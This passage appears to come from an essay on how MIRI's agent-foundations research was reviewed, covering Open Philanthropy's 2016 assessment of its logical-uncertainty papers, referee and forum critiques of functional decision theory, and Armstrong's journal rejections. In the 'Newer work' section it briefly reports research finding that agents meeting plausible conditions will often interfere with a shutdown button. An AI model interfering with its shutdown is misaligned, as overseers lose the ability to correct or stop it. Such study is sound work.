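P(*B*) + P(not *A*) → 1

Subtracting one line from the other shows that P(*A*) and P(*B*) must converge, so the reasoner learns to treat equivalent claims alike without seeing a proof that they are equivalent.

In *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016) studied how a reasoner could learn from experience to predict the results of computations. The reasoner sees the results of short computations soon and those of long ones much later, so the delay between a prediction and its result keeps growing. They showed that the usual way of scoring forecasters does not work when delays grow this way.

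In their example, forecasters predict a series of fair coins, the first coin once, the second ten times, the third a hundred times and so on. They learn how each coin landed only after making all their predictions about it. A sensible forecaster always says 50% and loses a quarter of a point per prediction. A gambler always says heads, and loses nothing if the coin lands heads and a whole point if it lands tails. By the end of the sixth coin, each has made 111,111 predictions, 100,000 of them about that coin, and the sensible forecaster has lost about 27,778 points. If the sixth coin lands heads, the gambler has lost at most 11,111 points, even if every earlier coin landed tails. A second gambler who always says tails does equally well if the sixth coin lands tails. After each coin is revealed, one of the two gamblers therefore has a better score than the sensible forecaster.

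The remedy was to compare two forecasters only on a sparse subset of their predictions, each made after the previous one's result was known. The gamblers then get one bet per coin, and their luck averages out. Garrabrant and colleagues built an algorithm on this principle and tried to prove that if a forecaster available to it makes the best possible predictions for part of the series, the algorithm's predictions for that part eventually become just as good.

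### What the reviewers objected to

One external reviewer of *Asymptotic Convergence* could not establish that the main theorem was true, because the proof had a gap that would count against a paper anywhere. At one step, the proof used a limit on the chance that a score exceeds a given number. The limit holds only for a number fixed in advance, but the number in the proof depended on chance. For example, a die has a one-in-six chance of showing six or more, but it is certain to show at least the number it lands on. The reviewer also found an unproved assertion about how the steps depended on one another, and suspected that the authors could repair the proof with considerable effort. Soares conceded that it was "a bit lax". Jessica Taylor wrote clarifications, which MIRI added to the paper, though Soares did not mention the step with the random number in his reply.

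The paper's other external reviewer complained of hand-waving and doubted the coin example. The reviewer thought the sensible forecaster's expected regret should vanish, since no other forecaster can expect to lose less. That is correct if the rival is chosen before the coins are tossed. Garrabrant and colleagues instead chose the rival after the tosses, taking whichever had done best, and the regret measured this way stays large. Both measures are in use, so a sentence comparing them might have prevented the misunderstanding.

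Several reviewers thought the paper neglected relevant literature. The one who found the gap listed nine works on learning with delays, some of which the paper had missed, and noted that it wrongly described one of the others as covering only bounded delays. The reviewer also asked why the paper ignored the simplest algorithm, the textbook weighted average of advisers. Soares replied that the coins were designed to defeat it. After a long run of heads, the weighted average gives nearly all its weight to the gambler who says heads, just before a new fair coin is flipped. The paper warned about methods of that kind but did not use the algorithm's usual name, so an expert in the subject overlooked the answer. Soares admitted that the notation was stranger than necessary and explained that "we aren't natives to this subfield".

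One reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* wanted a comparison with E. Mark Gold's work on learning a language from examples, and another pointed to research on the complexity of proofs. Misdescribing earlier work is a fault under any norm, but reviewers differ more over which related research a paper has to discuss, and a paper that belongs to no established subfield is related to many areas of research.

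The reviewers were also unsure why anyone would want these results. One saw no reason to think the conditions in *Inductive Coherence* were the right ones for describing how real decision-makers estimate probabilities or for helping them do it. That reviewer expressed enthusiasm for the general area, but had glanced at two or three other MIRI papers and concluded that their authors were smart people with "no real computer science sensibilities". Another asked for natural examples in which the new method gave sensible probabilities and older ones did not. Soares agreed that the paper should have included some, and gave one involving the standard axioms of arithmetic, which include infinitely many axioms about induction. Some earlier methods treat these as independent and so give a probability of zero to all of them being true together, which means a reasoner using those methods can't suppose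 that arithmetic holds.

Soares also defended MIRI's choice of problems more generally. He wrote that MIRI looked for questions that established methods don't suit, hoping that some deep problems are not especially hard once somebody tries them, and that its best results had come from "low-hanging fruit on strange branches". He added that such problems often fit poorly in academia, which was part of the case for a nonprofit to work on them. That is a respectable reason for choosing an odd problem, but a clear explanation then matters more because readers don't already know the motivation. The missing example would have been a weakness in a philosophy journal too.

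Reviewers' doubts about significance came closest to a pure clash of norms. The algorithm in *Inductive Coherence* runs in doubly exponential time. If stage *n* took 2 to the power 2ⁿ steps, stage 5 would take about 4 billion steps and stage 6 about 18 quintillion. A reviewer thought this was clearly relevant and noted that the paper didn't discuss it. Soares took "doubly exponential" mainly to mean "computable", which was progress because the older ideals of reasoning that MIRI wanted to improve on can't be computed at all. A logician might well have agreed with him, but an algorithm designer had good reason not to.

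Another reviewer made a sharper version of this complaint about *Asymptotic Convergence*. The reviewer found it "rather intriguing if not self-defeating" to use unlimited computing power to answer a question that exists only because computing power is limited. Soares's general defence was that one should first find out how to solve a problem in principle. That strategy is common and often fruitful, but here assuming unlimited computing power removes much of the difficulty that made the problem interesting.

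An adviser objected to *Inductive Coherence* on safety grounds, arguing that a reasoner that misses patterns may be safe if it knows how uncertain it is. A reasoner that satisfies the paper's condition, however, may be certain of something false today as long as it would eventually correct itself. The adviser preferred research like fixing Q-learning, a popular training method that systematically overestimates how good a situation is. Soares thought such research valuable but expected other people to do it anyway. He suspected that he and Open Philanthropy's advisers really disagreed about how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe without understanding how it reasons, and about whether basic research could change the kind of AI that people build.

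Both external reviewers of *Asymptotic Convergence* thought the results were easy. One guessed that a postdoc or junior professor could reproduce them in a couple of weeks, and the other thought a competent graduate student could do it in a day or two. Soares agreed with nearly all of the second, harsher report, including its view that the paper added little to existing knowledge. He wrote that neither this paper nor *Inductive Coherence* was compelling alone. In his view, the interesting discovery was that the simplest way to learn statistical patterns and the simplest way to respect logical relationships did not work together, and trying to combine them had led to logical induction. No external reviewer of either paper discussed that conflict, but an adviser who had read about it on MIRI's blog thought it might be more interesting than the paper.

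### Forecasts and a small grant

Before the reviews, Open Philanthropy had asked Soares for the probability that external reviewers would consider each paper good, bad or "meh".

| Paper | Bad | Meh | Good | What the external reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 25% | 65% | 10% | One very favourable report |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Two unenthusiastic reports |
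| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 35% | 57% | 8% | Two unfavourable reports |
| Kosoy's draft | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed, according to Open Philanthropy |

Soares correctly expected little enthusiasm for the two papers on logical uncertainty, and he predicted the complaints well. He expected reviewers to find *Inductive Coherence* correct but not obviously hard, and not to quite understand its problem, with some focusing on missing citations. He also expected people to accuse *Asymptotic Convergence* of overlooking standard simplifications. He wrongly assumed that most reviewers would not understand the HOL paper. He had also written that he would be "quite surprised" if anyone called the result in *Asymptotic Convergence* incorrect, and the reviewer who found the gap came close to calling it that.

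These forecasts show that Soares expected unsympathetic reviewers before he read the reports. They are much weaker evidence that the papers were better than the reviewers thought, since someone who knew the papers were mediocre would have made similar forecasts. As Open Philanthropy observed, MIRI had expected this reaction whether or not it had made substantial progress.

Open Philanthropy concluded that the work was "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", with the HOL paper as a notable exception. According to its summary of the advisers' discussion, all the reviewed output together was comparable to what an "intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" might produce in one to three years. The advisers thought a supervised student would do substantially better. Open Philanthropy also judged, more tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce AI risk compared with other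 research it might fund. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

MIRI nevertheless received a $500,000 grant, dated August 2016 in Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support* (2016). Open Philanthropy had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years. It made the smaller grant largely for reasons unrelated to the papers, such as MIRI's early work in explaining the alignment problem, the benefit of having people with unusual views in the field, and the time MIRI's staff had spent on the review. It was also unsure of its own technical judgement. Christiano, who had thought about these topics for longer than the other advisers, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work.

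### Was it a fair test?

A sceptical donor argued that MIRI should have submitted its best papers by academic standards, since doubts about its technical quality were well known. Soares blamed a misunderstanding. He had been asked for MIRI's most important results, and had counted the conflict between the two approaches to logical uncertainty as one of them. Open Philanthropy then sent out the two papers separately. If he had been choosing for technical difficulty, he would have preferred a paper by Andrew Critch on cooperation between programs and another on the "grain of truth" problem of how learning agents can each treat the others' actual strategies as serious possibilities.

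MIRI had offered the grain-of-truth paper, and Soares gave it at least a 40% chance of a good external verdict, higher than for any of the papers reviewed. Open Philanthropy left it out because it didn't meet other criteria, possibly because Christiano had co-written the paper on reflective oracles that it built on. The omission probably made MIRI look worse at proving theorems. But it doesn't explain the gap in the proof or the missing motivation, and MIRI had called the papers that were reviewed noteworthy.

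Soares also thought that the reviewers had mainly assessed the easy part of the work, because it is much harder to judge in retrospect how difficult an insight was. He said that the proof in *Asymptotic Convergence* had taken less than a week. He thought the impressive part was that Scott Garrabrant had seen why AIXI fails at reasoning about itself, identified two abilities that might fix it, and noticed that the obvious ways of providing them conflict. In his view, writing an algorithm for either ability was fairly easy after that.

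When another commentator suggested that the reviews had neglected this kind of theory-building, one of the reviewers disagreed and quoted the reports. The reviewers had asked why anybody should care about these sequences of sentences, and whether a learner needs information about the context of a computation. Both questions were about whether the definitions suited the problem. The commentator conceded the point. This exchange is the best evidence against the idea that computer scientists only value difficult theorems, because it shows that the reviewers considered the concepts and weren't persuaded by them.

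The reviewer then argued that one can't judge a definition separately from the theory people can build on it. The commentator answered that the right definition sometimes makes the answer to an important question extremely clear without sophisticated mathematics. Both claims can be true, but they lead to different decisions about a paper with a promising definition and only easy theorems. The reviewer would wait for the theory, while somebody who values deconfusion might accept the paper at once. Here, waiting would have worked out well, since logical induction appeared within months.

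The sceptical donor thought "inferential distance", the number of unfamiliar steps between MIRI's views and everyone else's, was a poor excuse. Dewey and Christiano had both worked with MIRI before, and the donor argued that if so much effort could not persuade even them, MIRI looked more like a "mystical tradition" than a research group. Soares accepted much of the blame. Dewey had kept asking which specific AI failure each line of research would prevent, and Soares had tried to answer, although MIRI didn't choose its problems that way. When Dewey wrote up his understanding halfway through the review, Soares discovered that many of his own explanations had failed.

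### A second opinion

Dewey's own estimate, in 2017, was that this research, once mature, had about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build safe AI if little other alignment research took place, and about a 10% chance given the alternatives. He saw the main alternative as training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. He knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms for ideal reasoning had helped anyone design or repair a real AI system. He still wanted the work to continue at roughly its existing size, because few others would do it and it might be more important than it looked.

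Dewey also thought it counted against the research that so few AI researchers championed it. He thought MIRI's isolation and odd style explained only part of this, because the reviewers had mostly described the papers accurately and one had admired the HOL paper. That is good evidence that they understood the mathematics, but weaker evidence that they understood the motivation, since one adviser openly speculated about why MIRI cared about logical uncertainty and another declined to guess.

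He drew the opposite conclusion about MIRI's decision theory, which had few supporters among professional philosophers. He was fairly sure that it was a significant advance, mostly because a few philosophers who had seriously studied it thought so. He therefore attributed its unpopularity to social factors and poor communication. He knew of no comparable group of experts who were impressed by the logical uncertainty research or the rest of the reviewed work.

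In October 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017) cites a "very positive review" of logical induction as a main reason for the grant. The unnamed reviewer was a machine-learning researcher with an interest in AI safety and an outstanding reputation in the field. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody with comparable qualifications who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. Its advisers' views, on balance, still left it sceptical, but it now saw a much stronger case that the research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable".

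A better paper was only part of the reason for the grant. Open Philanthropy had by then funded other groups working on AI risk, so it worried less that a large sum would look like a strong endorsement of MIRI. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), the money was meant to cover about half of a conservative budget, and MIRI had to be able to raise the rest elsewhere. One enthusiastic reviewer is also limited evidence, because Open Philanthropy had been looking for one.

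Logical induction was still as impractical as the papers the 2016 reviewers had disliked, but more followed from its one condition about betting. The sceptical donor had bet $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next assessment of MIRI would be no more favourable. The donor lost, and the winner had the money sent to MIRI.

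## What philosophy journals ask of a paper

Philosophers have argued about Newcomb's problem since Robert Nozick published it in 1969, so decision theory should be the easiest part of agent foundations to place in their journals. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz writes that a philosophy paper deserves publication if it makes a significant point, explains it clearly, places itself correctly in the existing literature and supports its main claims with coherent arguments. Schwarz, who works on decision theory, listed these standards when he published his referee's report on a paper by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The paper defended functional decision theory (FDT), which is meant for situations where somebody can predict or copy an agent's choice. Schwarz doesn't normally publish his reports, but he made an exception because Yudkowsky and Soares were well known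 outside academia and he wanted to explain why their theory had trouble gaining support among philosophers.

Schwarz's standards don't require a theorem, an experiment, or the referee's agreement with the paper. Schwarz says he is rarely convinced by the arguments in published papers.

### What the literature is for

In philosophy, discussing earlier work helps readers check a paper's claims, much as benchmarks and proofs do in other fields. When an author explains how a theory differs from its predecessors, readers can see what is new. The author also has to say whether the theory escapes any serious objections that philosophers have already raised against those predecessors. If the author criticises a rival theory in its best published form, a specialist in that theory can tell whether the criticism is fair.

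Adding citations achieves none of this by itself. Schwarz complained that the paper he refereed mentioned neither Justin Fisher's "disposition-based decision theory" nor David Gauthier's book *Morals by Agreement*, although both closely resemble FDT and respond to the same puzzles. The public version, *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017), differs somewhat from the one Schwarz read and has a sentence naming six people with similar ideas, including Gauthier. A reader learns that Gauthier had a similar idea, but not whether FDT ever recommends a different choice, or whether objections to Gauthier also apply to FDT.

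### How the theory works

Most decision theorists favour one of two theories. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent picks the act with the best effects. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), it picks the act that would be the best evidence of a good outcome, whether or not it causes that outcome. Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent treats its way of deciding as a fixed mathematical function and asks which output of that function would lead to the best result.

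Yudkowsky and Soares compare an agent and its predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the world. Neither calculator affects the other, but if both work and both add 6,288 to 1,048, both will show 7,336. It would be odd to imagine one of them correctly giving a different answer while the other's answer stayed the same. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is just as odd for an agent to imagine choosing differently while an accurate prediction of its choice stays the same.

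In their version of Newcomb's problem, with $1,000 in the visible box and perhaps $1,000,000 in the opaque one, the predictor is right 99% of the time. An FDT agent compares

one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

and takes one box. A CDT agent takes both, because its choice can't change what is already in them, and usually leaves with $1,000.

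EDT also recommends taking one box, but it differs from FDT when an act is evidence of something that the agent's way of deciding doesn't influence. Suppose a woman hears a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest predictor who knows whether the rumour is true sends her a letter asking for $1,000, which explains that he sends it only if she has no termites and will pay, or has termites and won't pay. Once she has the letter, paying would be evidence that she has no termites, so EDT recommends paying. But if the chance of termites is 10%, people who pay such letters lose $100,900 on average and people who refuse lose $100,000, because paying changes only who gets a letter, not who has termites. FDT and CDT both recommend refusing.

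FDT gives a different answer from both older theories if the second box in Newcomb's problem is transparent too. The predictor fills it only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. An FDT agent who can see the million still leaves the $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a story by Derek Parfit presents the same choice. A driver finds someone dying in the desert and offers a lift in return for $1,000 on reaching the city. The driver is good at detecting lies and leaves behind anybody who won't pay. Many people think the passenger should pay, even once safely in the city, but would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that such intuitions depend too much on how the story is told.

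### The referee's report

Schwarz agreed that the paper made a significant point, but thought it fell short on his other three standards. He couldn't tell whether FDT was a rival to CDT or a version of it. In many passages, Yudkowsky and Soares seemed to say that you should take one box because you would then find a million in it. Several leading causal decision theorists already define an act's value by what would happen if you did it, so on this reading FDT would be a special case of their theory with an unusual view of what would happen. That view needed an argument, because if the box in front of you is empty and nothing you do can affect it, we would naturally say in English that you would get an empty box.

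Elsewhere in the paper, the agent instead supposes that FDT recommends a certain act. A blackmail example shows that the two suppositions differ. Refusing to pay is meant to be good because blackmailers don't target people who refuse. But an agent who isn't blackmailed has nothing to refuse, so a situation without blackmail can't be an example of what would happen if the agent refused. Schwarz advised using only the supposition about FDT's recommendation, and listed the passages that would have to change.

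That left the harder question of how to suppose that FDT recommends something it doesn't. If FDT in fact recommends one box, then "FDT recommends two boxes" is a mathematical falsehood, like a wrong sum. Mathematicians sometimes suppose falsehoods, such as that there is a largest prime number, to derive a contradiction, but anything follows from a contradiction. By that method, if FDT recommended two boxes, the opaque box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars. An agent therefore needs a rule for what stays fixed when it supposes the falsehood. Schwarz asked, for instance, whether FDT's answers to other problems should stay the same when one imagines a different answer to this one. If they don't, FDT could recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem.

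Yudkowsky and Soares knew about this gap and called it the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT, but they considered it a technical difficulty, since people manage to reason about unproved mathematical claims that may be false. The gap is closely related to the five-and-ten problem, where the program also has to reason about a choice it won't make. Agent-foundations researchers count a clearly stated open problem of this kind as a result, but Schwarz was refereeing a paper presented as a new theory of rational choice, and he was worried that it included so little about the theory's central operation.

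Schwarz also doubted Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that James Joyce's representation theorem applies to FDT. Such a theorem shows that anyone whose preferences obey certain rules acts as if maximising expected utility, and Joyce's covers both CDT and EDT. It assumes that a person's probabilities stay coherent when they suppose an act, and that the act happens in the supposed situation. Schwarz argued that a mathematically impossible supposition probably violates the first assumption, and that the blackmail case violates the second. He didn't think FDT needed such a theorem for publication, but he objected to the claim that it had one.

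Yudkowsky and Soares also stated repeatedly that FDT agents do better than others, limiting the claim to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in the problem at hand. A causal decision theorist would say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair by that definition, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the box. Schwarz could vaguely see a reading on which FDT wins in many fair problems, but that reading seemed tailored to FDT. He found the criticisms of CDT and EDT largely unoriginal, superficial or mistaken, and complained that Yudkowsky and Soares had ignored almost all the detailed versions of CDT in favour of Judea Pearl's comparatively sketchy one.

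Schwarz recommended that the journal accept a resubmission with major revisions, but the editors rejected the paper because it still had serious problems after one round of revisions. He found their decision understandable, though he thought a few more rounds could probably have made the paper publishable. He noted that highly ranked philosophy journals accept fewer than 5% of submissions. In his opinion, this paper failed mainly because its presentation wasn't as clear and accurate as it could have been, not because its authors were outside academia.

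### Why Schwarz thinks FDT is wrong

Separately, Schwarz disagrees with the theory itself. In one case he considers, someone can ruin you by revealing a secret and wants a single payment of $1 to keep quiet. You will never be in such a situation again. Schwarz thinks you would be insane not to pay. Under FDT, you should refuse, because people who refuse are unlikely to be blackmailed, but he can't see how that matters to someone already being blackmailed. He admits that this isn't much of an objection, because neither side can prove its judgement from premises the other accepts.

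Yudkowsky and Soares do let an FDT agent pay if the blackmailer makes enough mistakes. In their example she asks for $1,000 and threatens $1,000,000 of damage. If she mistakenly threatens 0.09% of those who would refuse, refusing costs $900 on average, which is less than paying. At 0.11% it would cost $1,100, and an FDT agent would pay. (The public version prints 0.011%, a slip that makes refusing cost only $110.)

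Whether FDT agents do better depends on whether one compares outcomes in a given situation or over a lifetime. Among people already facing a blackmailer, those who pay do better, but people known to refuse may do better over a lifetime because they face fewer blackmailers. Schwarz accepts that purely selfish agents might do better over their lives with FDT in a world like ours. But a CDT agent with different desires could get much the same benefit. An agent too proud to give in will refuse blackmail, and one who cares about her twin as much as herself will cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Such an agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which Schwarz thinks practically never comes up.

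He also offers a case in which FDT seems to do worse. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than never have existed. His father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man might not exist, so FDT recommends having them. A CDT agent with the same father has no children and is happier. A defender of FDT can reply that this comparison gives both men a father who followed FDT. If each father had followed the same theory as his son, the CDT agent would probably never have been born.

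A commenter on Schwarz's post argued that most of his examples were impossible, because a perfect predictor would never blackmail an FDT agent. Schwarz replied that he meant predictors that are very reliable but can be wrong. He preferred to test theories on a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how the agent came to face them, but admitted that he couldn't prove this was the better test.

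### The defence that a journal accepted

A leading journal, *The Journal of Philosophy*, did publish another defence of FDT, *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020), in its May issue. Benjamin Levinstein is an academic philosopher. An earlier version for the 2017 Formal Epistemology Workshop in Seattle (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) listed his affiliations as Rutgers University and the University of Illinois.

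The two papers use very different examples. Yudkowsky and Soares open with the twin prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem, then go on to the strange cases with transparent boxes and blackmail letters. In the anonymised manuscript of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares focus on cases where they expect readers to agree on the right answer. They accept that philosophers are too divided over Newcomb's problem to use it to decide between theories, and they leave out the transparent boxes and the kind of blackmail that Schwarz found absurd.

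Their title comes from a story in which Death tells a man in Damascus, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man can stay or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. Death has already predicted where the man will be, and is never wrong. The man values his life at $1,000. If he is 90% sure he will stay, he also thinks Death is 90% likely to be in Damascus, so CDT values staying at $100 and fleeing at $899. But as he comes to expect that he will flee, staying looks better again. Joyce proposed that the man keep revising his beliefs until the two options look equally good, which happens when he gives staying a probability of 50.05%.

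Levinstein and Soares explain this solution in detail, then argue against it with an example from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. For $1, someone offers the man a truly random coin that even Death can't predict. If he lets the coin decide where he goes, he has a 50% chance of surviving, whereas if he decides for himself, he will certainly die. But under CDT he should not buy the coin. CDT treats Death's location as independent of his choice, so the better of staying and fleeing is worth at least $500, and using the coin is worth $499.

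A causal decision theorist might escape by finding an alternative to Joyce's solution, so Levinstein and Soares added a case of their own. The man may now also climb Mount Olympus, at a price. If he dies there he gets to talk to the gods, which he would enjoy. These are his payoffs:

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
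| Stay in Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Wherever Death is, the man would get more in at least one of the cities than on Olympus, so every standard version of CDT rules Olympus out. But Death will be wherever the man goes, so he gets nothing in either city and 500 on Olympus. FDT therefore recommends Olympus.

Levinstein and Soares engage with the literature by describing the best available version of the rival theory, showing where it fails, and answering the likely reply. They also argue that a case others had proposed as a counterexample to FDT leaves out details FDT needs. Yet their manuscript cites only 21 works, not counting a few references removed for anonymity, while *Functional Decision Theory* lists 47. They cover FDT's predecessors as briefly as Yudkowsky and Soares do, naming Wolfgang Spohn, Christopher Meacham and Gauthier in one sentence.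 Schwarz's complaint about Gauthier would apply to both papers.

Levinstein and Soares also acknowledge that there is still no full theory of how to suppose a mathematical falsehood, or of when two algorithms are similar enough to count as the same. They leave both questions to later papers and argue that FDT's advice is clear in the cases they discuss. They don't claim that a representation theorem covers FDT. They are bolder about the rival theories. In the manuscript they call the counterexamples to those theories "fatal", but the printed abstract omits that word.

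One pair of papers isn't enough to tell which of these differences mattered. A trained philosopher, less contentious cases, three years between workshop and print, and a different journal with different referees could all have helped, and with acceptance rates below 5%, luck surely matters too. But FDT's unusual advice and unfinished foundations didn't make it unpublishable. Since then, other academic papers have listed FDT among the theories that recommend taking one box.

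### MacAskill's critique

William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher, noticed that many people in Yudkowsky's circle took FDT very seriously, while academic decision theorists did not and hardly any had explained why in public. He posted his own objections, *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019), on a forum that Yudkowsky's circle read, and warned that the piece was sloppier than a philosophy paper.

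MacAskill's best-known example has two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take that box, and the right one is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion times, simulated you and put the bomb on the left only if the simulation chose the right box. Her note says she expected you to choose the right. Under FDT, you should take the left box, because if your way of deciding led you to take it, the simulation would have taken it too and there would be no bomb. MacAskill thinks that under any acceptable theory, people who are certain of each option's outcome should take the best option, and FDT breaks this rule.

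Abram Demski of MIRI replied in the comments that he had understood FDT as an umbrella term, left vague partly on purpose. He preferred to defend updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. A UDT agent chooses the plan that is best according to the probabilities it had before observing anything, and follows that plan whatever it sees. Planning to take the left box saves $100 in nearly every case and leads to burning to death in about one in a trillion trillion cases. Demski thought it fair to judge the choice by these odds, since the story describes how the bomb got there.

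MacAskill had objected that someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches, but then found they preferred hummus, shouldn't choose avocado because of what they had expected. Demski answered that the best plan was always to choose whichever sandwich one turns out to like, so following UDT leads to the sensible choice. Another commenter pointed out that the bomb story doesn't specify whether the simulated agent saw a bomb. If it didn't, an agent who does see one can infer that the predictor made a very rare mistake, and following UDT also means taking the right-hand box.

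This exchange defined "doing better" much more clearly than the paper had. Demski's test is expected utility according to the agent's initial probabilities, and MacAskill found it striking that Yudkowsky and Soares hadn't mentioned it. Schwarz had asked for this kind of clarification in his report. A causal decision theorist can still reject the test, so the argument isn't settled, but both sides then know what they disagree about.

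MacAskill also argued that FDT often gives no way to tell whether a predictor is running the agent's algorithm. For example, a foreign calculator might put a minus sign in front of every answer where ours has none, and leave it out where ours has one. It may be calculating something different, or the sign may mean the opposite there, and nothing in the machine determines which. Many predictors also don't run anything like the agent's algorithm. One might just know that Scots tend to take one box and the English two. Levinstein and Soares accept that if a predictor looks only at eye colour, an FDT agent should take both boxes. MacAskill thinks this gives up much of the original reason for FDT, because the case for taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor made its prediction.

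MacAskill suspected that FDT's defenders were answering a different question from other decision theorists. Moral philosophers distinguish what makes an act right from which rules are best to live by. A utilitarian, for example, may do more good by almost never lying than by calculating the effects of each lie. CDT and EDT assess acts, but Yudkowsky and Soares often argue from how well FDT agents do over time. He suggested using CDT to assess acts and characters separately. It could then be right to betray one's opponent in a prisoner's dilemma, and also right to become the sort of person who cooperates. Philosophers had drawn this distinction long before, and using it would have made *Functional Decision Theory* easier to assess.

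### Seven journals for one paper

Stuart Armstrong had more trouble with philosophy journals than Soares did. *Anthropic decision theory* (Armstrong, 2011) discusses the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which experimenters put a woman to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they wake her twice and make her forget the first waking. Philosophers disagree about whether, on waking, she should assign tails a probability of 1/2 or 2/3. Armstrong instead asked how she should act.

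Suppose that each time she wakes she can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. At a price of *x* she loses *x* after heads, and after tails she gains 1 − *x* twice. If she cares about her total winnings, her expected gain is

½(−*x*) + ½ × 2(1 − *x*) = 1 − 1.5*x*

and she should pay anything up to 67 cents. If she cares about her average winnings per waking, she should pay only up to 50 cents. What looked like a dispute about probability has become a question about what she values.

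In the discussion below the forum post *The doomsday argument in anthropic decision theory*, Armstrong said he had submitted the paper to *Philosophical Quarterly*, *Philosophical Review*, *Mind*, *Synthese*, *Erkenntnis*, *The Journal of Philosophy* and the *Harvard Review of Philosophy*, one after another. All of them rejected it, some after asking for revisions and a few only narrowly. Referees thought it wasn't important enough, or were committed to finding the right probability. Some said he explained it badly, but they disagreed about which parts.

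Armstrong blamed academics for staying in their "silos", but he also gave a diagnosis close to Schwarz's standards. Philosophers in this area work on probability, and his paper called their question meaningless but did not cite the work that might have supported that claim. A specialist therefore had little reason to give up the question. Dai thought the next thing to try was adding this support.

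Dai's own bad experience was in cryptography. As an intern at an industrial research laboratory, Dai found a fairly simple improvement to a widely used method and spent a month or two writing it up with help from a former professor. A leading conference rejected the paper, with comments so short that Dai couldn't tell how to improve it and concluded that none of the reviewers had understood the main idea. The former professor was unsurprised and asked where they should send it next. Dai instead gave up on academic publishing, preferring to post ideas informally and get quick comments from interested people. This experience helps explain why UDT began as a forum post, though it is weak evidence about philosophy journals.

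Another participant had found academic publishing more pleasant. This commenter said that it took a great deal of "academic market research" to learn what people in a field wanted, but that the work ended up stronger.

### Newer work

Philosophy journals have since published work on problems that MIRI raised. In 2025 *Philosophical Studies* published Elliott Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem*, on nearly the same shutdown-button problem that *Corrigibility* posed ten years earlier. Thornley proved three theorems which suggest that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often interfere with the button, even when they must give something up to do so. In his subtitle he presents the problem as a puzzle for decision theorists, so philosophers can see immediately why the paper belongs in their journal.

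The argument over FDT continues mostly on forums. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, a critique from June 2026, argues that decision theory is about which choices are wise, not which dispositions are useful or how to program an AI. One reply accused its author of winning by definition, and added that a significant share of the most accomplished philosophers now working in industry accept some form of FDT. A post the following month proposed reframing the forum's approach as "commitment theory", which would make it less of a rival to CDT. Demski has written a paper on whether updateless agents can trust themselves.

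Proofs can make such disputes more precise. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) proves that CDT agents do at least as well on average as followers of any theory that always picks the same act. The proof assumes that a decision theory affects an agent's payoff only through the act the agent performs. Yudkowsky and Soares would reject that assumption for Newcomb's problem, where the predictor studies how the agent reasons before deciding whether to fill the box.

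## Did deconfusion research lack an academic home?

In 2018 Soares said he was uncomfortable about writing academic papers because he knew of no AI venue where MIRI could announce that "we used to be confused about X, and now we can say Y". He thought Y usually sounds obviously true once somebody states it, so it is hard to present as an impressive result. His complaint was only about AI venues, but others claim more broadly that this research had no academic home at all.

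A venue is a natural home for a line of research if its reviewers know enough to judge what the research mainly contributes and normally accept papers for that kind of contribution. A venue can fail this test even if it has accepted some papers from that research. The Interactive Theorem Proving conference accepted Fallenstein and Kumar's paper on software that replaces itself because it did something new with a proof checker. A paper that explained equally well how a machine can trust its successor, but contained no machine-checked proofs, would probably have been rejected.

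The argument that deconfusion research had no natural home has four premises:

1. Its main product is a better concept or a better question.
2. Reviewers at every large kind of venue require something else: measured results or a theorem in machine learning, hard proofs in theory, and engagement with earlier literature in philosophy.
3. Supplying the extra thing costs researchers more than they get back, or turns the problem into a different one.
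4. No smaller venue filled the gap.

MIRI's researchers would accept the first premise for most of their work. The second is roughly right for machine learning and theory, but much weaker for philosophy, where researchers regularly publish improved concepts. When Schwarz refereed the paper on functional decision theory, he agreed that it made a significant point and asked for a clearer account of it, which meant more of the same kind of work. The argument therefore rests mainly on how much effort it takes to write a suitable paper, and on whether smaller venues were open to this work.

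### Where MIRI's papers went

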